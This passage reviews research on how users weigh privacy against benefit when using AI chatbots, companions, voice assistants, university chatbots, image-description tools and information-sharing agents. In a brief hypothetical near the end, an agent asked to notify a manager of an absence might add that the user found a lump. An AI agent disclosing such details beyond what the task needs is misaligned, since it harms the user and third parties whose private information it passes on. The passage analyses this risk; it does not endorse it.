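Eight of the 19 interviewees said they accepted a privacy risk to get something useful. A man who had asked ChatGPT to explain his medical results called this tradeoff "a fair game". A woman who wanted help with her résumé said the chatbot couldn't improve the document without the private details in it.

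This is close to the privacy calculus in users' own words, but people can call almost any past choice worthwhile. If someone decides differently when the risks or benefits change, that is a stronger sign that they are weighing them. Three of the eight had also avoided certain tasks because of privacy concerns. One of them used ChatGPT for emotional support but wouldn't tell it his household's income when he wanted financial advice. He asked in general terms, got a less helpful answer and gave up.

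Fifteen of the 19 participants, including six of the eight who accepted risks, had also looked for a compromise by removing or falsifying details or asking only general questions.

Interviews also reveal benefits and drawbacks that most questionnaires miss. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Participants generally trusted the companion but were sceptical of the company behind it, or resigned to what it might do. One thought Replika was safer than a friend because a bot wouldn't tell anyone. That makes sense for horizontal privacy (privacy from other people), but the company still receives the whole conversation.

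Several of these users worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much data. They saw the shared history as the foundation of the relationship. Deleting it would remove much of the benefit, B, so the privacy calculus predicts that they will keep the history even if they distrust the company.

Perceived empathy can also change how users weigh privacy against benefits. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Almost all described this empathy as a simulation, yet almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. Most took no action to protect their privacy in those conversations.

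Users can confide in a chatbot while knowing it isn't a person. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. In the decision rule, this lowers c, the discomfort of exposure. A few others assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take more care with their data, which would lower their estimate of p.

### Mistaken beliefs about where data goes

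Even a careful trade-off can go wrong if it rests on a false belief. Zhang, Yao and colleagues asked participants to draw how ChatGPT produced its answers. Eight pictured a search of the internet or a database. Four had only a vague idea, and one of them compared it to magic. The six who described a model that generates one word after another all had technical backgrounds.

Participants' beliefs about training matter more for privacy. Eight thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of its answers. They found it hard to imagine a model repeating their details to a stranger, so they were likely to overlook that risk. Ten expected their messages to influence later answers, although two thought this would affect only the answers they themselves received.

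Learning about the risk had a limited effect. Only three participants raised it themselves. When the researchers explained it to the other 16, four became more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared. The others stayed calm for reasons such as not having shared anything they considered sensitive. Their calm may have been reasonable, since chatbots seem to repeat private chats only rarely.

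Fourteen of the 19 interviewees didn't know they could opt out of training, and many liked the idea once they heard about it. In 2023 the easiest way to opt out also turned off chat history, and none of the interviewees found the separate form that avoided this. But their liking the idea in an interview is weak evidence that not knowing about it was the main obstacle. In the later British survey by Malki and colleagues, most people who knew about the opt-out hadn't used it.

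Memory causes similar confusion. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only one chat. If the woman with the lump believed this, she might start a new chat on Monday and assume that ChatGPT no longer had her medical history, when those details could still be in its memory.

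Other participants confused memory with training and feared that their words would become part of the model everyone uses. This fear discourages disclosure, so correcting the false belief behind it could make these users more open. Users who disclose more because they wrongly believe a chatbot keeps nothing after each chat could become more careful if they learned otherwise.

#### One company or several

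Chatbots increasingly connect to other services, which gives users more to misunderstand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They asked about first-party ecosystems, such as Gemini's, where the chatbot connects to its own company's services, and third-party ecosystems, such as ChatGPT's, where it connects to other companies' services.

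Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of the third-party arrangement, which led them to trust it more and worry about it less. That arrangement isn't necessarily safer, because connecting a chatbot to outside services can allow more companies to receive the data.

*Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, a 2026 study hosted on Google's research site, examined the same contrast using two scenario-based surveys of 486 people in total and 16 follow-up interviews. Participants sometimes trusted third-party ecosystems more for personalisation, but felt more in control in first-party ecosystems when data went to outsiders. The paper calls these patterns paradoxical.

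Users' explanations may make more sense than they seem to, because trust and control are different. Someone might prefer a chatbot whose maker doesn't already have her email, but find it easier to manage sharing from a single Google account. Survey respondents could therefore rank the two arrangements differently if asked only about trust than if asked only about control.

### Resignation

Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people, nine of whom justified disclosing their data by saying it was already available elsewhere, such as on social media or in government databases. One woman said she ran the same risk with Instagram or Facebook.

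But seven of these nine also censored or changed some of what they told chatbots, or asked only general questions. They would have had no reason to do this if they thought they had lost all control. They seem to have given up on keeping some facts private while still trying to protect others, so a survey question about whether people have "given up" on privacy could miss the distinction.

Researchers also use "resignation" for attitudes that may not be resignation. Chiu and Foote include a companion user who didn't "really care too much" because the data probably wouldn't matter in the long run. That sounds more like indifference or a low estimate of the harm. Another user in the same study is a clearer example of resignation, because they assumed the provider would keep a copy of any deleted chat. One of the Chinese participants similarly doubted that deleting a memory in ChatGPT would remove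 it from the company's database.

Evidence that a protection works should sway resigned users but not indifferent ones. One participant in the study by Cao and colleagues said he would feel much more confident if an independent body confirmed that companies deleted temporary chats. This is one man's prediction about himself, but researchers could test it by showing some users such confirmation and recording how many then open a temporary chat.

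### Habit and privacy panels

Some people don't weigh privacy risks against benefits because privacy isn't on their minds. They type or paste what they need and carry on. In a chat log, habit and convenience can look like efforts to protect privacy. One of the 19 ChatGPT users pasted only parts of her résumé because she was "kind of lazy" and didn't want to select the whole document.

Interviews are poor at detecting when people aren't thinking about privacy, because asking about privacy makes them think about it. Think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, are better for this. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, ten computer science students thought aloud while using an imitation of ChatGPT. The researchers didn't reveal their interest in privacy until afterwards.

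The students' tasks included drafting emails and searching long documents, and the material contained names, addresses and social security numbers. In the first session they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. Mostly they didn't consider protecting the information, whereas the privacy calculus would suggest that they considered it and decided against it.

One to four days later, they did similar tasks with a privacy panel added to the chatbot. When a student pressed send on a message that contained certain identifying details, the panel held it back and listed them. The student could then:

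- replace a detail with a label, such as "[SSN]" for a social security number;
- replace it with a fake one;
- make it less specific, for example by reducing an address to a state and ZIP code;
- send the message unchanged.

Students could edit one detail at a time or every detail of the same type. The panel also had shortcuts to the settings for memory and training.

With the panel, students paid more attention to privacy and did more to protect it, sometimes editing messages by hand. They also became more aware of the training opt-out and used it more. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with suggested edits, indifference to privacy can't easily explain the change, but the study can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of saving students effort.

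The comparison has other weaknesses. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice or growing suspicion about the study's purpose may explain some of the change. The sensitive details were also invented, so students didn't risk exposing their own information by pasting them, although the instructions encouraged them to treat the details as real.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes the same panel and probably the same ten students. The researchers asked students what information they considered sensitive and how they could protect it, at least a week before the first session and again at least a week after the second. This tests what students remember and can explain, but not what they do without the panel. A third session with the panel removed would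 show whether their habits had changed.

### When users see what a chatbot could infer

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people what a model could conclude from their disclosures, which a panel that only previews those disclosures can't do. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users loaded their own chat histories into the tool, and a language model drew inferences about things like their identity, relationships and goals. Each participant chose six inferences to rate, and the tool added others it flagged as especially sensitive, bringing the total across participants to 215.

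Participants were more curious than distressed. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences were wrong, such as one based on a job advertisement the user had pasted. Others were accurate but concerned something the user wanted to keep private, such as gender identity or unpublished research.

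Participants seemed less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. One woman's reaction to an inference that she might be socially isolated was "Oh, my God, it knows." Inferences that participants found intrusive but unsurprising had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. These averages cover only 12 and 23 inferences, but they suggest that people may object to opaque processing partly because they didn't expect the result.

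Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of the same inferences:

| Who would use the inference, and why | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Outside apps, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

The nine participants with high general privacy concern were still fairly comfortable with the provider's use, averaging 3.56. The other nine must have averaged about 3.9. Replacing the provider with an advertiser lowered comfort by 1.17 points, roughly three times the difference between the two groups. For these users, the recipient and purpose seem to matter more than how much they worry about privacy in general, as contextual integrity would suggest.

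The privacy calculus can explain some of this, because advertisers offer users little in return. It does not explain as well why the outside apps, which could be useful, received the lowest rating. Their risks may also be greater, since an app might act on a mistaken inference.

These ratings don't show that people would keep disclosing as much after seeing such inferences every day. The researchers' tool produced the inferences, so participants weren't seeing what OpenAI had concluded about them. The participants were also regular users who knew a lot about AI, and people who find such inferences intolerable may already have stopped using the service.

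### Explanations made up afterwards

Suppose that a week later a researcher asks the woman with the lump why she told a chatbot about it. She might say that a quick answer was worth the risk. She could say this in good faith whether she weighed the two on Friday night or was frightened and never thought about the company.

Some of the interviews show signs of this problem. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had already decided that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy, and so was comfortable with the inferences. But the tool had only just revealed the inferences, so the participant couldn't have weighed them when making that decision. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues asked a woman to draw how ChatGPT worked, she said, "I never thought about that before." She may have formed the beliefs in her drawing during the interview, in which case they can't explain what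 she had disclosed earlier.

Another man said that an empathetic chatbot makes people share identifying information "without even knowing it". He may be right, but people can't remember disclosures they didn't notice making, so his statement is a theory about chatbot users. An interviewer could easily mistake it for a report of his own experience.

An interviewer's questions can also make it look as if users are weighing benefits against risks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked about the advantages and disadvantages of memory, then concluded that users continuously perform a privacy calculus. People asked for advantages and disadvantages will usually name some of each, and at least one participant had never used the memory feature. The answers show that people can weigh benefits against risks when asked, but the students in the think-aloud study mostly didn't do so unprompted.

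Interviews are even less suitable for estimating how common each explanation is. Nine of the 19 participants in the *Fair Game* study mentioned resignation. Even if the sample had been random, that would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about a quarter and 70% of users. But the researchers mainly chose people who used chatbots every week, and one person who qualified refused to take part because of concerns about sharing sensitive data. Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot.

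Interviewers often stop recruiting when new interviews produce no new kinds of answers. This is a sensible way to collect the range of explanations, but a reason that one person gives can then appear beside one that nearly everybody gives. People also don't always mention every reason that applies to them.

The explanations also overlap within one person's account. The woman with the résumé accepted less privacy in exchange for better advice. She also said that her data was already available elsewhere, didn't know about the training opt-out, and pasted only part of the document because selecting all of it was too much trouble. A survey that allowed only one reason would record her as calculating, resigned, ignorant or acting out of convenience, and would miss most of her explanation.

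## How concern differs between kinds of application

Sensitivity, stated concern and privacy salience can all differ between applications, and they don't always differ together. A diagnosis is more sensitive than a packing list because exposing it could do more harm. Stated concern is what a user tells a researcher, and salience is how much she is thinking about privacy as she types. The woman with the lump might worry a great deal about a medical chat and very little about a translation, yet forget about privacy during both. Her information on Friday night was very sensitive, but she was probably thinking about the lump rather than the company. A cookie banner, by contrast, can make her think about privacy while she looks up a recipe.

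Most researchers measure only sensitivity or concern. Salience is harder to measure because asking people about privacy makes it more salient. The best comparisons of applications come from asking the same people about several uses, because any differences in their answers then can't be due to a change in the sample.

### Nine kinds of task, rated by the same people

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about tasks an AI agent could do for them. The 45 tasks covered nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The privacy score combined answers to two questions, one about data being shared with third parties and one about sensitive inferences. People answered both questions almost identically (a correlation of 0.91), so the score can't show which of the two worried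 them more.

| Area | Privacy concern (1 to 5) | Desired automation (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 |
| Physical health | 3.16 | 1.95 |
| Work | 3.09 | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 |

Concern averaged 2.85 overall, so the three remaining areas (household tasks, travel and communication) must have averaged about 2.65. People wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37).

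People were equally concerned about privacy in finance and mental health, but they wanted an agent to handle much more of their finances than of their mental health tasks. For mental health tasks, 31.8% wanted no automation, compared with 18.7% for finance. People were fairly relaxed about privacy in creative work, but wanted slightly less of it automated than their finances.

The privacy calculus can account for this if the benefit, B, differs between areas. Few people would miss looking for unused subscriptions, but many enjoy writing stories, and a person in distress may want a human listener. The survey offers some support for this explanation. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, and trust in AI agents was lowest for mental health (2.49 out of 5).

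### Whether concern affected the choice

Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how each rating was related to desired automation with the other ratings held constant. Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.473 points more desired automation, while each extra point of privacy concern was associated with 0.003 points more, effectively zero. Even at the lower end of the margin of error, desired automation would be only about 0.14 points lower at the highest level of concern than at the lowest.

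Concern may still matter despite this result, because holding trust constant removes any effect that concern has *through* trust. If, to use an invented figure, each extra point of concern lowered trust by 0.3 points, it would lower desired automation by 0.3 × 0.473 = 0.14 points, or 0.57 points across the whole concern scale. That is as large as the gap between finance and mental health, but a model that compares people with equal trust would still estimate the effect of concern as zero. Such an effect is realistic, since the survey of Jordanian shoppers described earlier found that more concerned people trusted a platform's algorithms less.

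The model also controlled for how far people wanted the AI to lead when it worked with a human. That preference is so similar to how much of the task they wanted the AI to do that controlling for it could hide much of the effect of concern. Because the model adjusted for the area of life, it can't show whether people hold back from automating their finances because finance is more worrying than travel. It also estimated one average effect for all nine areas, which could obscure whether concern matters for a therapy journal but not for a packing list.

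Adjusting for trust would be reasonable if trust came before concern, for example if people worried about their data because they already distrusted the agent. The survey can't show which came first, but publishing the estimate for concern with and without trust and leadership in the model would show how much that estimate depends on the adjustment.

Among people willing to pay something for a one-off automated service, each extra point of concern was associated with an offer about 8% higher, which doesn't fit the idea that concern simply puts people off. This may be because some of the tasks that expose the most are also the ones where help is worth the most. However, the offers and agents were hypothetical, and 88% of the participants considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

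### How often privacy comes to mind

The same survey contains some indirect evidence of how readily people think about privacy. Participants who wanted a task at least slightly automated described in their own words how the AI should do it, before they reached the privacy questions about that task. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of these answers into eight categories, none of which was about privacy, though a few privacy remarks may have ended up in the category for reliability, accuracy and safety. In 16.4% of the answers, participants wanted the AI to adapt to the user's preferences, history or circumstances, which usually requires personal data.

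The absence of a privacy category is only weak evidence that privacy was not prominent in people's minds. The researchers asked how the AI should work, not what might go wrong, and people who rejected automation over privacy never saw the question. Still, when the questions named privacy, the average concern was close to the middle of the scale. The computer science students who thought aloud while using a chatbot showed a similar pattern before they had a privacy panel.

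People may also seem more careful in some studies than in others because some studies make the privacy risk more noticeable. In Zou's choice experiment, people put a higher dollar value on privacy when the task was more sensitive. But a person who would pay more to protect a medical chat than a recipe may treat the two alike when nothing on the screen mentions human reviewers.

Wheeler and colleagues can't compare salience between areas in this way because all participants went through the areas in the same order, starting with household tasks and ending with personal finance. By the time they reached personal finance, they had answered eight rounds of privacy questions, which could have made them more alert to privacy or tired of the subject. If researchers randomised the order, they could count how many people mentioned privacy unprompted in only the first area each person rated.

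### Sensitive chats and acceptable recipients

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% had used ChatGPT for health advice. At least 29% must therefore be in both groups. About a third of the sample had discussed their personal finances with it, and a quarter had used it for mental health support.

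People can consider information sensitive without wanting to keep it secret, so sharing it isn't necessarily a privacy paradox. For example, they show their medical records to doctors. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the general importance of privacy at 89 on average, but their privacy concerns about their own ChatGPT conversations at only 64.

Sensitivity also did not determine what people would let a chatbot use. Respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than the contents of emails, yet their willingness to give a chatbot access in return for more personalised answers averaged 63 out of 100 for their chat history and only 17 for their email. The average for email was still only 25 when the reward was a subscription worth $200 a month. Contextual integrity may explain the difference, since the chats took place with a chatbot, while the emails come from another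 setting and other people wrote many of them.

The researchers then tested what makes it acceptable to pass chats on. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random:

- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a large technology company;
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China;
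- the purpose, such as advertising, training AI models or fighting terrorism;
- which conversations the recipient got;
- whether anyone had informed the user or asked for consent;
- whether the conversations were anonymous;
- whether software had removed identifying details.

Respondents rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate each detail's effect separately.

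| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Nobody informed the user, instead of asking for consent | −4.2 |
| Identifying details stayed in | −2.0 |
| Conversations were not anonymous | −1.4 |
| Someone informed the user but did not ask for consent | −0.4, not significant |
| A large technology company received them, not a hospital | +1.3, not significant |
| The purpose was advertising, not improving AI for users | −0.7, not significant |

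Respondents objected most when data was collected without the user's knowledge. They reacted about the same whether the user was informed or asked, which suggests that they objected mainly to secrecy. But the scenarios never said whether a user who was asked had agreed, so they are a poor test of how much consent itself matters.

All of these effects are small. Sharing with a hospital scored about 41 with every safeguard in place and about 34 with none. Respondents leaned against sharing even with every safeguard, so they may have disliked the idea too much for the details to matter.

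The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference, which is surprising because Monteiro and colleagues found that people were much less comfortable with advertisers using inferences about them than with the chatbot's provider doing so. The scenarios may have shown no difference because every recipient in them was an outsider, so respondents never compared an outsider with the company they had chosen to talk to.

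The order of the details may also have affected the result. The recipient, location and purpose always came at the start of a scenario, and the three details that mattered always came at the end. Half of the respondents finished the survey within 17.5 minutes, which left them at most 35 seconds for each of the 30 scenarios. Someone reading that many nearly identical paragraphs might well skip to the last few lines. Researchers could check this by shuffling the details.

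### Voice assistants

Chatbot users choose what to type, but a voice assistant has to listen for its wake word and may record speech that wasn't meant for it. The privacy calculus doesn't fit these recordings well because the speaker never decides to disclose anything. The choice comes earlier, when someone puts the device in the room or leaves its microphone on.

Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *From Framework to Practice*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who used voice assistants. On five-point scales, participants averaged 3.61 for perceived risk, 3.00 for benefits, and 2.52 for transparency and trust.

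The averages don't establish the persistent privacy paradox that Campbell and colleagues see in these results. Participants who perceived more risk also reported more protective action, with a correlation of 0.31, while trust was almost unrelated to protection. Confidence in managing their own privacy was as closely related to protection as perceived risk was, so a worried person who can't find the settings may do no more than someone who isn't worried.

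Benefits distinguished frequent users from occasional ones much better than risk did:

| | Daily or weekly users | Monthly or rare users |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 3.54 | 2.43 |
| Perceived risk | 3.50 | 3.72 |
| Protective action | 2.97 | 3.09 |

This fits the privacy calculus if most people see similar risks but differ in how useful they find the assistant. Someone whose hands are busy in the kitchen gains more from it than someone sitting at a keyboard. People may also get used to the risk through daily use. However, the benefit scale isn't entirely independent of the outcome, because one of its four statements was that the benefits outweigh worries about data collection.

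Participants were much more likely to say they refused certain features (3.98) than deleted their voice history (2.47) or reviewed permissions (2.41). This is the opposite of what the simple rule suggests, since refusing a feature gives up its benefit and deleting old recordings usually doesn't. But a person can refuse a feature once, while deletion has to be repeated as recordings accumulate. Refusing also prevents a recording, whereas someone who deletes one has to trust the company to erase it. Some young people in earlier focus groups believed that devices would record them "no matter what", and one had disconnected the microphone inside their phone.

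A smart speaker's recordings have a wider audience than chats in a private chatbot account, because several people may share the speaker and an adult often controls its settings. A teenager who asks it about contraception might worry more about a parent finding the recording than about an employee of the manufacturer hearing it. A general survey question about unauthorised access to voice data would not separate these two fears.

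### University and commercial chatbots

Some universities now offer their own chatbots, so the same people can compare their university's tool with a commercial one. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) reports that students and employees trusted their university's chatbot more than ChatGPT and had fewer privacy concerns about it.

Trust in the university explains only part of this. People who trusted the university more also trusted its chatbot more, but the chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT did not depend on that trust. The paper suggests that greater openness, the university's branding or having to log in through its network may have reassured users.

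The paper also suggests that the institutional setting and the lack of a warning in the chat made users less alert to false answers. A familiar logo could likewise lead people to assume privacy protections that the service doesn't have. The University of Michigan gives users at least a stated basis for confidence, since its *ITS AI Services Privacy Notice* (2025) sets the goal of collecting only what the university needs to support people's use of its AI services.

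However, the more private tool may be less useful. Yang, Wang and Schaub surveyed 260 students and employees at Michigan for *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*. Respondents preferred commercial tools for accuracy and efficiency but rated the university's tools higher for privacy and transparency. A student there who keeps using ChatGPT may care about privacy but think the better answers are worth the extra risk.

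People may also not want their university to see some of their questions. If the woman with the lump worked at a university, she might use its chatbot for unpublished research but ask ChatGPT about her health, because the university employs her and OpenAI's employees will probably never meet her. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare the two chatbots separately for health questions and for work.

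### Image description for blind and sighted people

A blind person who receives a printed bank statement may have to ask a friend, relative or carer to read it aloud. An AI tool that describes images can read the statement instead. The benefit, B, then includes greater privacy from those people, even if a company receives a copy of the statement.

Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, surveyed 1,735 American AI users between July and October 2025, including 368 who were blind or had low vision. They asked people who already used image description whether they would prefer an AI tool or a human to read sensitive information:

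| What happens to the images | Blind or low-vision users who prefer AI | Sighted users who prefer AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't save or share them | 60% | 55% |
| The tool shares them with a technology company | 16% | 21% |

Among blind and low-vision users, the share who prefer AI falls by 44 percentage points when a company receives the images, although the task and the tool's usefulness stay the same. This is one of the clearest results in favour of the privacy calculus, and general indifference to privacy can't explain so large a drop. The result also fits contextual integrity, since the recipient has changed.

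Blind users did not accept more data sharing than sighted users, even though they gain more from the tool, but the 5-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. This may be because the question offered a human reader as the alternative. A blind person who rejected the AI tool could still get the information, so the tool benefited her only to the extent that she preferred it to a person. If nobody was available to read the statement, more people might accept the sharing.

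Overall, 55% of the survey's participants considered AI less private than working with humans, and only 16% considered it more private. When a support request involved sensitive information such as an account number, 73% preferred a human to a chatbot, compared with 55% when it involved nothing sensitive. These figures compare AI with people in general, but preferences may also depend on who the person is. A blind user might be comfortable having a stranger at a bank read her statement but not having her brother read it, or the reverse.

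The researchers told participants what would happen to the images, but a person holding a phone over a bank statement can't see whether the picture stays on the device. Some participants used AI to read tax forms and medicine labels. Without knowing what they believed about those tools, we can't say whether they were acting against their stated preference.

### Agents that share information for someone

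A chatbot user gives information to a company, but an agent can also pass it on to people she knows. Suppose the woman asks an agent to tell her manager that she will be away on Monday. The agent would only need to say that she has an appointment, but if it has access to her chats, it could add that she has found a lump. Her estimate of p must therefore cover the agent's judgement as well as the company's handling of her data.

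Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied the limits people set on sharing information. They assigned 169 participants to imagine being the sender of a message, its recipient or the person it was about. In some conditions an AI agent shared the information, and in others a person did. Each participant judged ten scenarios, each with nine versions of the message that combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information.

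One participant imagined a friend's agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant accepted general versions of the message but rejected more detailed ones. A survey question about whether the agent might share "health information" would not have distinguished between them.

Across the scenarios, participants were less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an AI agent did the sharing. But when a message was about someone other than the sender, recipients were more willing to accept detailed versions from an agent if the details didn't identify anyone. A single score for concern about agents could hide these opposite effects.

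The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. The sender saves the effort of writing, while the person described bears much of the risk and may never see the message. The sender may not see it either if the agent works automatically. If the agent asked for approval before sending, the sender would see the disclosure, and some of Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted this kind of control. One wanted an agent to arrange appointments but get approval before confirming them. The person whose trauma or illness the message describes would still have no say.

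Guo and colleagues chose scenarios that broke established privacy norms, so their results help show which details people object to, but not how often people would object to an agent's ordinary messages. A language model wrote the different versions of each scenario, and one researcher checked those for 15 of the 60.

### Comparing the applications

These studies can't produce a reliable ranking of applications from most to least worrying. A score of 3.61 for voice assistants doesn't necessarily indicate more concern than 3.32 for financial agents, because the questions, ages and countries differ. A single score can also combine opposite feelings, as with the companion users who trusted the character but not the company behind it. In the table, only the rows from Wheeler and colleagues report answers from the same people on the same scale.

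| Application | Evidence about concern | Strength and comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and finance agents | 3.32 out of 5 for each (Wheeler and colleagues) | Comparable with the next two rows. Hypothetical tasks. |
| Physical health agents | 3.16 out of 5 (Wheeler and colleagues) | Same scale and people. |
| Learning agents | 2.34 out of 5 (Wheeler and colleagues) | Same scale and people. |
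| General chatbots | 82% call the conversations sensitive (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*) | Measures sensitivity, so not comparable with concern scores. |
| Voice assistants | 3.61 out of 5 for perceived risk (Campbell and colleagues) | Different questions. Canadians aged 16 to 24 only. |
| University chatbots | Less concern than about ChatGPT (*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*) | Thin. Shows a difference between two tools, not a general level of concern. |
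| Image description | 16% of blind or low-vision users prefer AI if a company gets the images (Silverman and colleagues) | Large difference between data practices. A stated choice, not a concern score. |
| Agents that share information | Less acceptance of identifying details when an AI shares them (Guo and colleagues) | Thin. One study of norm-breaking scenarios. |
| Companions | Trust in the character, doubts about the company | Thin. Interviews with 15 users and no comparable score. |
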